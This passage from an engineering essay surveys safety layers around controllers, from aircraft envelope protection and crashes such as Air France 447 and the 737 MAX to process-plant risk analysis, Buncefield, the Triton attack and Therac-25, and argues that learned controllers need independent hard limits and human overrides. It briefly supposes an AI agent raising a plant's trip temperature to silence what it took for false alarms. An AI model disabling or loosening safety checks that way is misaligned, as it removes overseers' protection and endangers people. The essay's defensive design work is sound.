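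A soft limit also depends on the controller to treat resistance as a warning and to judge correctly when to ignore it. A learned controller that outputs a number can't be expected to do either unless its designers build that in. For an untrusted controller, a hard limit is more useful, and a person outside the control loop should hold the override.

The best-known example of the protection helping a crew is the January 2009 landing of a US Airways A320 on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines. In the last 150 feet of the descent, the aircraft was slow enough to activate the angle-of-attack protection, and US investigators found that the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. Everyone survived. The same captain might not have stalled an unprotected aircraft either, and prevented accidents rarely leave clear evidence. Fatal loss-of-control accidents have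 been rarer in the generation of airliners with this protection than in the previous generation, but the newer aircraft also have better displays and engines, so the protection may account for only part of the difference.

### Air France 447: protection withdrawn

Air France flight 447, an A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. It measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Near storm clouds at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. In an example of such a blockage from the BEA, an A330 flying at 272 knots shows an airspeed of 97 knots, and its computers calculate a 249-knot tailwind when there is actually a 30-knot headwind.

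At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate 2 law. Eleven seconds later, one of the two copilots in the cockpit said they had lost the speed readings and mentioned alternate law. The other raised the nose to more than 10 degrees. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and was still stalled when it hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board. Normal law would have kept the angle of attack below the stall angle whatever the copilot did with the stick.

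Withdrawing the protection made sense because the angle at which a wing stalls depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. An A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. With a false reading of Mach 0.3, the computer would set the angle limit too high, possibly too high to prevent a stall. With a reading that was too high, it could push the nose down in normal flight.

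But the weather that blocked the probes also made the aircraft difficult to fly by hand. It was dark and turbulent, and at high altitude small stick movements could use up the remaining margin. The protection had been available through hours of normal flight, but it switched off just before the copilot pulled the aircraft into a stall. Any layer that switches itself off when its data become doubtful has this weakness, because the faults that make the data doubtful also tend to make control harder.

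The stall warning was the only remaining safeguard against the stall. It sounded for up to 54 seconds without interruption, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The pilots never mentioned it, and the cockpit did not display the angle of attack that triggered it. Flight Safety Foundation gives two possible explanations: the crew thought the warning was false, or they mistook the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign that they were flying too fast.

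The design of the warning made this harder. When all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. A pilot could therefore stop the warning by holding the nose high and restart it by lowering the nose, which is the correct way to recover. This happened during the descent. The 60-knot rule was meant to prevent false alarms and made sense for an aircraft on the ground, but in this case it silenced the warning as the danger increased.

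Pitot blockages usually clear within a minute or two, and the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilot's display, comes back by itself once two air data sources are valid again. The protections did not come back, because the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight. In the terms used for Simplex switches, the loss of protection was latched but the loss of guidance was not. A pilot could therefore see the familiar bars return while still having less protection than usual.

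The copilots, who were the human fallback, also had no training in flying an airliner by hand at high altitude after losing the airspeed readings. Airline crews seldom practise this in service, because the autopilot flies the cruise and normal law prevents stalls. BEA's 41 safety recommendations included better initial and recurrent training. An operator who names a person as the fallback for a learned controller should expect that person's skill to fade through the same lack of practice, and to be needed when the instruments are least reliable.

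### Qantas 72: protection acting on false data

Eight months before the Air France accident, the protection on another A330 stayed on while receiving bad data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the unit was probably labelling values of one quantity as another, and it marked the false air data as valid.

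The flight control computers normally averaged the first two of three angle-of-attack readings. If either differed greatly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single spike, but a false value could get through if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. The protection then acted as though the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

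The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The pilots could switch off an air data unit, but nobody could have identified the faulty one in two seconds. Airbus later issued a procedure for crews to follow if a unit failed this way again.

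The other two units worked normally throughout, so the aircraft had enough good data to reject the spikes. The flaw was in the rule that combined the readings. Peer review, simulation and a formal safety assessment in the early 1990s had not revealed it. Airbus later redesigned the rule. According to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), bad data from any one unit cannot affect the new version.

This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. The ATSB judged that rate acceptable under the certification rules because the flaw was very unlikely to cause anything worse than it did on this flight. That seems reasonable for a layer that also prevents stalls. But designers still have to count wrongful interventions as hazards and set a separate limit for them, as the designers of the F-16's automatic pull-up did.

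### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors outvote a good one

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in place. Their readings agreed, so the computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct.

The frozen readings were ordinary values for a climb and did not jump, so a test for sudden changes would not have caught them. The software lowers the permitted angle of attack as the Mach number rises, and during the climb the limit fell to the frozen value. The protection then pushed the nose down near 31,000 feet. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and they then had to hold the stick back to stay level.

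The pilots could see from their other instruments that the aircraft was not close to a stall. They contacted the airline's technicians and then switched off part of the air data system. That forced the computers into alternate law, which removed the protection. The aircraft landed in Munich with nobody hurt.

Having three sensors protects against the failure of one only if the sensors fail independently. If each angle-of-attack vane froze independently on one flight in 10,000, two would rarely freeze on the same flight. But vanes of similar design on the same aircraft fly through the same cold, wet air, so they can freeze together. Engineers call this a common cause, and engineers at process plants have methods for estimating its effect. A different kind of measurement is a better check than another copy of the same sensor. For instance, an aircraft's weight, speed and load factor give a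 rough estimate of its angle of attack without using the vanes.

The flight also strengthens the case for an off switch. The crew turned the protection off deliberately, with advice, after they had the aircraft under control. This was safe because the pilots had good evidence that the protection was wrong and could fly without it.

### Boeing 737 MAX: great authority and one sensor

Boeing added an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX, which is not fully fly-by-wire. Larger engines, mounted further forward, had changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, and MCAS made it handle more like earlier 737s. When the measured angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

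MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation and could activate again after the pilot corrected the movement, so the limit on each activation did not limit the total. Similarly, a cap on each AI agent's restarts does not limit the total restarts across a fleet. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped an unwanted nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but this did not stop MCAS, even though Boeing had long favoured letting pilots override automation by force.

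In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after its sensor also failed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Pilots could disable MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew did this on the same aircraft and landed safely. But Boeing did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed until after the crash, so both Lion Air crews had to recognise the problem from its effects while other warnings were sounding. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but an off switch is of little use if the person can no longer undo what the layer has already done. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser's manual wheel against the air loads. The power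 came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. With only two sensors, the computer can't determine which one is right, so staying off is sensible for a function the aircraft can fly without. MCAS now acts only once per high-angle event, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. Because its authority is limited, MCAS can activate wrongly without causing a fatal crash, which better sensors alone would not ensure.

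### The A320 computers in 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records, lists the altitude loss as about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 22 had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the event lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was switching between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which calculate the control laws. The maintenance entry in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* lists a pitch fault in the second ELAC, which the airline replaced. The primary controller therefore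 corrected an error in the layer beneath it, which reversed their usual roles.

A month later, Airbus told operators that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In the message, quoted by AirInsight, Airbus traced the weakness to a particular ELAC model running software version L104. On 28 November, the EU regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to remove that version before the next flight, except for short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The order affected around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Many were repaired by reloading the previous software, which took a few hours at most, but some older aircraft needed a hardware change. The US regulator, the FAA (2026), issued a matching emergency order the same day.

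*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how a software update could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. A single energetic particle can flip one bit in a processor, changing a 0 to a 1. Aircraft computers usually mask this by having several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one with the error. Software can also protect against flipped bits. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, which Daniels worked on, the program kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted, and restored any copy that no longer matched.

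Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software had too little protection of its own. If he is right, a single flipped bit could have affected the elevator even though the aircraft had spare computers.

The new function may itself have been a protection. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, links to a FlightGlobal article whose URL describes the update as designed to protect against loss of control in flight. If so, the event would resemble Qantas 72, where software meant to prevent an accident caused one, but investigators have not confirmed this.

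Investigators have not established the radiation explanation either. The US investigation remains open, and its published account mentions a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, describes the ELAC's role just as cautiously. It keeps the ban on the affected computers but allows airlines to install approved versions other than the old one. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that experts disagree over whether radiation or the switch between computers was the root cause. The two explanations are compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could have produced both the wrong command and the switch.

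According to EASA, the fault could, in the worst case, move the elevator far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. Normal law has a load factor limit to prevent pilots from doing this, but on the A320 the ELACs calculate both the elevator commands and that limit. A limit that runs on the same computer as the commands it checks can stop a bad command from the pilot, but it may fail when the computer does.

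## Independent layers of protection in process plants

On the A320, the same computer calculates the elevator commands and the limit on them. Chemical plants normally use separate computers to run the process and to shut it down, each with its own sensors and valves, and add further protections in case both fail. Engineers estimate how often each protection fails and multiply the estimates to predict how often all of them will fail together. The prediction is reliable only if the protections fail independently and the controller doesn't trigger them more often than the engineers assumed.

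### The layers around a reactor

Suppose two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat, and cooling water holds the mixture at 80 °C. (These figures are invented.) If the cooling fails, the mixture warms, the reaction speeds up, and the pressure may burst the vessel. Six layers guard against this:

1. **Process design** reduces the hazard itself. A smaller vessel has less to release, and a strong enough one can hold the highest pressure the reaction can produce.
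2. **The ordinary control system** adjusts the cooling water to hold 80 °C. This is the primary controller.
3. **An alarm** at 95 °C tells an operator to cut the feed.
4. **The safety instrumented system** trips the reactor at 110 °C by closing separate feed valves.
5. **A relief valve** opens if the pressure gets too high.
6. **Containment**, such as a wall around the vessel, limits the damage after a release.

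Each layer needs enough time to act before the next. If the mixture warms by 1 °C a minute, the operator has 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip. At 5 °C a minute, the operator has three minutes, which is probably too little time to find the cause and respond, so the engineer shouldn't count the operator as a layer.

Two international standards cover the electronic layers. IEC 61508 applies to safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, summarises the order of preference in IEC 61508. Engineers should make the design itself safe where they can, then add protective devices, and rely on instructions to users last.

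### What counts as independent

IEC 61508 defines two failures as dependent if the chance of both happening is greater than the product of their separate chances. IEC 61511 requires engineers to look for such dependence between the protective layers, and between those layers and the ordinary controls.

A layer is independent if it still works after the original fault and after the failure of any other layer. A trip that shares the control system's thermometer, valves, power supply or computer is not independent.

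Under IEC 61511, an engineer cannot assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year, unless it meets the standard for safety systems. This is a sensible rule for a learned controller too, since nobody can prove that it fails less often.

### Multiplying the failures

Engineers call the calculation **layer of protection analysis**. Suppose the control system loses control of the reactor 0.1 times a year, the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten, and the trip and the relief valve each fail on one demand in a hundred. Then

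0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one accident in a million years.

Now suppose half of the losses of control come from a faulty thermometer that also supplies the alarm and the trip. In those cases only the relief valve is left, and the accident frequency is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000 years. Even if the shared thermometer caused only one loss of control in a hundred, accidents would be about 11 times as frequent as in the original calculation. A separate thermometer would usually reduce the risk more than a better trip would.

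### Safety integrity levels

A **safety function** is an action that brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. IEC 61508 grades safety functions in four **safety integrity levels**, or SILs. If a function is needed at most once a year, its grade depends on its average **probability of failure on demand**. If it is needed more often, its grade depends on its hourly rate of dangerous failures.

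| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's trip is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Process plants rarely use SIL 4, and IEC 61511 tells engineers to change the process instead if they can.

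Besides requiring a low failure rate for each grade, the standards govern how developers specify, write and test the software, because programming errors don't occur at random. The technical report calls these errors **systematic failures**, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing or the procedures.

### A controller that works at the limit

An operator replaces the reactor's control system with a learned controller that gets more product by running the reactor hotter. The controller drives the process to its limit 20 times a year without having a fault in the usual sense. The other layers are unchanged.

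| | Ordinary controller (per year) | Learned controller (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Process reaches its limit | 0.1 | 20 |
| Operator also fails | 0.01 | 2 |
| Trip also fails | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Relief valve also fails | 0.000001 | 0.0002 |

The accident frequency is now 2 in 10,000 years, 200 times as high as before. To restore the original figure by improving the trip alone, the engineer would need a trip that fails on only one demand in 20,000, which is in the SIL 4 range. It would be much cheaper to stop the controller from approaching the limit, for instance with a command limit or a safety filter. These layers can reduce the risk even if the engineer doesn't trust them enough to count them as protection.

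The trip in this example now acts twice a year instead of once in a hundred years. That rate is beyond the range for which IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand, so the estimate of 2 in 10,000 is rough. IEC 61511 requires plants to compare the actual number of demands with the number assumed in the design. After installing a learned controller, an operator should make this comparison within weeks rather than waiting for the next scheduled review.

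The operator's failure rate may change too. An operator who sees an alarm every few weeks, nearly always without consequences, may come to treat it as routine. In its guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

### Faults that stay hidden until a test

A trip may not operate for years, so a stuck valve can go unnoticed until the plant needs it. Engineers call such a fault **dangerous undetected** and look for it with a **proof test**, a periodic check that the whole device works, from sensor to valve.

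If dangerous undetected faults occur at a rate λ and staff test the device at intervals of *T*, the chance that the device is broken rises from zero after one test to about λ*T* just before the next. The average is λ*T*/2. For a rate of 2 per million hours and a yearly test, it is

0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088.

A second device that can trip the plant by itself should help a great deal. If the two fail independently, the average chance that both are broken is (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.0001. But a common cause, such as dirt in a shared pipe or a technician who makes the same mistake twice, can disable both, and engineers write β for the share of all failures that happen this way. IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β, which usually gives between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. With β at 10%, the pair's probability of failure is

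βλ*T*/2 + ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 = 0.00088 + 0.00008 = 0.00096.

Common causes account for nine-tenths of the total. Adding a third identical sensor and requiring two of the three to agree before the plant trips gives 0.0011. The extra sensor reduces false trips but doesn't make the trip more dependable. Testing every six months instead of every year cuts the pair's figure to about 0.00046, and using different types of sensor would reduce β.

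Proof tests can also miss faults. If a yearly test finds only 90% of them and the rest remain until someone replaces the device after ten years, the single device's probability of failure nearly doubles, from 0.0088 to 0.017. That moves it from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1.

The same reasoning explains why the standards treat frequent demands differently. A trip that fails on one demand in a hundred with yearly tests breaks about once every 50 years. If two demands a year arrive at random, then in about 57% of these failures a demand will arrive before the next test. Once the trip has missed a demand, staff know it is broken and can repair it. Allowing for these repairs, the learned controller leads to about 1.1 accidents per 10,000 years, still over 100 times the original figure. With even more demands, the yearly test hardly matters, and the risk depends on how often the trip breaks.

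### Buncefield: a separate switch that could not work

Petrol Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had an ordinary level gauge and a separate emergency switch, but it still overflowed on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, an investigation report by the Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major accident hazards, explains how this happened.

All three level alarms relied on the gauge. At 3:05 a.m. it stuck while petrol was still flowing in, so none of the alarms could sound. The emergency switch, set above the alarm levels, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it also failed. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded soon after 6:01. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

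The switch had a test lever that, when raised, set off the alarm circuit as a full tank would. The switch stopped working if the lever dropped, so a padlock was supposed to hold the lever level after the test. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they installed the switch without it. The lever could therefore drop after a successful test and disable the switch.

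The gauge had stuck 14 times since late August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always log the fault. If a trip that fails once in a hundred demands had been needed every time the gauge stuck, the trip would have failed about once every two years.

The operators were not a separate layer either, because they used the alarms to decide when to stop filling and sometimes let the level rise past the highest alarm. When the gauge stuck, they lost both their routine signal and their warning. They also couldn't see the flow in the pipeline, and didn't know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The emergency stop button on their screen had never worked, because nobody had connected it.

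Comparing the inflow with the level would have revealed the stuck gauge. The Competent Authority says later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the two disagreed. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that the depot's system already had a similar function, but that staff had apparently not set it up correctly for this tank.

Poor maintenance was the common cause of the faulty gauge and the disabled switch, although the two worked on different principles and might have looked independent on a wiring diagram. The same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and neither the contractor nor the depot kept track of whether they worked. The investigators point out that the failure of each device left the depot more dependent on the other.

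The depot had also run tanks without a working switch. By early April 2004 staff knew that Tank 912's previous switch was broken, but they kept using the tank and didn't replace the switch until 1 July. A trip that is out of service for 12 weeks of a year has an average probability of failure of at least 0.23 for that year, whatever its SIL.

The outer layers also failed. The walls around the tanks leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through them, and fuel and firefighting chemicals polluted the groundwater. The spark that ignited the vapour probably came from the fire protection system itself, when the firewater pump started.

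The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in the tanks. The switch's manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. The pin is a better safeguard than an instruction about the padlock, because it works even if nobody reads the instruction.

### Triton: reprogramming the safety system

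In 2017, attackers broke into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, a security company that investigated, reported in December that the attackers had gained remote access to an engineering workstation used to program the safety controllers. They then used malware, which FireEye named Triton, to try to reprogram the controllers. Some controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down, which led the owner to investigate.

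Shutting down on an internal disagreement is good design, and here it prevented the attackers from quietly taking over the trip. But the attackers probably triggered the shutdown by accident, so the plant's owner can't rely on a similar warning next time. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, said that a physical key had been left in the "Program" position. In the "Run" position, which NIST recommends, the key is meant to block changes to the program.

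A probability of failure on demand does not cover this kind of event, because it assumes that faults in the trip are unrelated to when the plant needs it. An attacker can disable the trip and then cause the overheating, so the chance of both is much greater than the product of their separate chances. In the reactor example, an attacker who controls both computers leaves only the relief valve, the containment and perhaps an operator whose screen may show false readings. An AI agent with access to the workstation that programs the trip could do the same damage by mistake, for instance by raising the trip temperature to stop what it took for false alarms.

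Keeping the safety system on separate hardware is not enough if people can reprogram it over a network that also reaches the ordinary controls. The plant also needs separate credentials, a connection opened only for maintenance, and a key that someone must turn by hand.

### AI inside the safety function

Standards bodies have so far given little support to putting AI in the trip itself. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Some engineers may still want to use it there, perhaps because a neural network can recognise danger in a pattern of readings that no single threshold would catch.

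The report sorts AI by where engineers use it. At level A, AI is part of the safety system, and at level B it only helps developers build that system. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separated enough to have no effect.

The report also sorts AI technology by how well developers can assure it. Developers can use existing safety standards for Class I technology. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. Deep neural networks are more likely to be in Class II or III.

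The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The learned controller that reaches its limit 20 times a year therefore belongs there, even if it is not wired to the trip. An operator claiming level D must show that the controller cannot raise the demand rate, which again requires a limit on how close it can get to the trip point. At levels A to C the AI must finish learning before it goes into service, while at level D it may continue to learn.

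TR 5469 also describes placing a conventional safety function around an AI controller, much like the arrangements in earlier sections. If the safety function also uses AI, developers have to justify its independence from the controller. Using separate teams, training data and hardware can make shared errors less likely, but the networks may still fail together. If two networks each miss one dangerous state in a hundred and half of those misses are shared, the pair still misses about one in 200.

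A technical report can only advise, but this one's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1. A proposal published by the British standards body BSI argues that existing general standards don't comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt there. The series was still in preparation in spring 2026, when comments closed on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples.

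In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partner agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models are unreliable and tend to make up plausible but false answers. The agencies accept some uses of machine learning near the equipment, including maintaining a known safe state.

These documents record the opinions of engineers and agencies, not measured failure rates for AI trips. Their caution is still justified, because the evidence needed for a safety integrity level (SIL) is hard to produce for a neural network. To show with 95% confidence that a trip fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 representative demands without a failure. A simulator can generate that many in an afternoon, but the engineer must still show that they resemble the demands the reactor will produce.

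AI can still add protection if the plant's safety does not depend on it. TR 5469 allows for level C techniques that reduce risk further, provided their failure would not make the risk unacceptable. At Buncefield, security cameras recorded white vapour around the tank soon after the petrol began to spill, but nobody pressed the fire alarm until 6:01. A model monitoring the footage might have warned the control room earlier, and if it had missed the vapour, the depot would have been no worse off. But CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, so the model would have to be right often enough for staff to keep paying attention to it.

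## Mechanical and hardwired devices that software cannot override

Some safety devices act through physics or fixed wiring, so no instruction to any computer can prevent them from acting. The Triton attackers could try to reprogram a plant's safety trip because it was a computer, but a relief valve has no program to change. A device belongs to this class if it would still act when every programmable machine on the site was running the worst program it could run.

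### How six of them work

A **spring-loaded relief valve** has a disc that a spring holds over an opening. The fluid pushes on the disc with a force equal to the fluid's pressure times the disc's area. If the area is 5 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 500 newtons, the valve opens at 10 bar. It closes again when the pressure falls.

A **rupture disc** is a thin sheet, usually metal, that bursts at a set pressure. It has no moving parts to jam, but it can't close again, so the vessel keeps venting until its pressure is gone.

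A **fuse** is a thin conductor that carries all of a circuit's current. Doubling the current quadruples the heat, which melts the conductor and breaks the circuit.

A **mechanical overspeed trip** shuts off the steam to a turbine that spins too fast. This can happen when the generator suddenly loses its electrical load, because little then resists the steam. The trip is a small weight in the spinning shaft, held in by a spring. The outward force on the weight is *m*ω²*r*, where *m* is its mass, ω the speed of rotation and *r* its distance from the centre, so a speed 10% too high raises the force by 21%. The force also grows as the weight moves out. If it grows faster than the spring force, the weight flies all the way out and strikes a lever, which releases the oil pressure that keeps the steam valves open.

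Plants typically test a turbine's overspeed trip at about 110% of normal speed, according to *Operating Experience Feedback Report* (Ornstein, 1995), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Rotors can burst at speeds not much higher than that. In a 1970 factory test, a turbine rotor burst at 117% and threw an eight-ton fragment about 1.3 kilometres.

A **hardwired emergency stop** uses a contactor, a heavy switch that stays closed only while current flows through its coil. Pressing the button breaks the coil's circuit, so a spring opens the contactor and the machine loses power.

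Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and when breakers cut the current, the rods fall into it.

### Losing power as the trigger

The emergency stop and the control rods are **de-energise-to-trip** devices. They need power to keep the plant running, so a cut cable or a dead controller triggers the protection. The other four need no power, so they can still act during an outage. In all six, the energy for the protective action comes from a spring, a raised weight or the fault itself.

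This arrangement causes more unnecessary shutdowns, because any loose wire can stop the plant. It also protects only against loss of power. If a short circuit bridges the contacts of an emergency stop, the coil stays energised even when someone presses the button. Designers therefore often give the button two separate circuits.

The parts between the shutdown signal and the control rods can also jam. In February 1983, both of the breakers that should have released the control rods at Salem Unit 1, in New Jersey, failed to open automatically twice, three days apart. Each breaker had an undervoltage relay that should have opened it when the signal voltage disappeared. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times.

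The NRC then required many reactors to connect the automatic signal to a second device in each breaker, called a shunt trip, which opens the breaker when it receives power. A shunt trip would not work in a power cut, but the undervoltage relay acts when it loses power, so a single electrical fault is unlikely to disable both.

### Devices that only look hardwired

A modern protective relay is usually a small computer that measures current and voltage, and its firmware determines when to open a breaker. An emergency stop button may be only an input to a controller, in which case pressing it does nothing if the program has frozen. The 22 °C cap in the data hall is a number in a file. All three fail the test because they depend on software, even if they are on the same panel as devices that don't.

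Turbine protection has been moving in the same direction. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, published a guide to replacing mechanical overspeed trips, which use weights and springs. It calls them obsolete, although most power plants still had them at the time. *Steam Turbine Overspeed Protection Systems* (2022), from the insurer AEGIS, describes electronic systems with three channels as the latest advance. Staff can test one channel while the other two protect the turbine. But a plant that removes the mechanical trip loses a layer of protection that nobody could disable through software. If an AI agent with access to engineering software controls the turbine, it would be better to keep the mechanical trip and add the electronic system.

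Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that software often replaces the standard hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and often controls the backups that remain.

### Aurora: damage through a breaker

A generator must turn in step with the grid before the breaker between them closes. In 2007, the Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a generator by closing this breaker when the two were out of step. If both sides have voltage *V* but are out of step by an angle δ, the voltage across the open breaker is 2*V* sin(δ/2), which reaches twice the normal value at 180 degrees. Closing the breaker then drives a large current through the generator, and magnetic forces wrench the rotor towards alignment.

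According to EPRI, the breaker in the test opened and then closed out of step several times, and the repeated mechanical stress eventually damaged the generator. SEL, a maker of protective relays, says the video shows the machine jolting and small pieces flying off the coupling between the engine and generator.

A breaker can protect a generator or damage it, depending on the commands it receives. If software sends those commands, the breaker does not limit what the software can do.

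Sources disagree about the test's significance. SEL says that CNN, which broadcast the video, sensationalised the risk. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora*, a trade commentary, denies that the laboratory had switched off the usual protection and says independent consultants had configured the protection to industry standards. If so, ordinary protective relays did not prevent the damage.

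Out-of-step closings also happen without an attacker. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes two that occurred during commissioning at the Canadian utility. After the first, the crew found a misconfigured governor and blamed the disturbance partly on drift in the breaker's closing time. They did not consider that the breaker might have closed 180 degrees out of step, and they continued testing.

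Fixed wiring can also fail. Energy Central's *Catastrophic Generation Event Analysis* reports a case in which a synchronism-check relay should have stopped a breaker from closing out of step. Someone had connected a fault recorder to monitor the relay's output. The recorder's input short-circuited, which let current bypass the relay and reach the breaker's closing coil, and the breaker closed.

### Therac-25: the same fault with and without interlocks

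*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts the history of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, added a computer to machines that could already work without one and kept the standard hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 to rely on its computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks.

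The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times that of electron mode, because a metal target and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the beam. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the beam came on at X-ray strength with the turntable in another position, the patient would receive a huge dose.

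Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*, explains that radiation therapy machines traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to prevent treatment with the turntable in the wrong position. The Therac-25 had three microswitches that sensed the turntable's position, but software read them. A 1983 safety analysis by AECL, the manufacturer, apparently left out software errors. It gave a probability of 4 in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode, without justifying the number.

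Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. The best-documented cases happened in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986, an operator there typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The screen confirmed the settings and showed that the beam was ready. But the program missed the correction because it had already moved past data entry and was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. A separate part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. The software appears not to have checked whether the turntable position matched the beam settings.

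The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. She was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the intended 180. The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. On 11 April, the same sequence of keys led to a fatal overdose in a second patient.

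The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message at will. The fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription fast enough, which is why experienced operators had encountered it and AECL's engineers had not.

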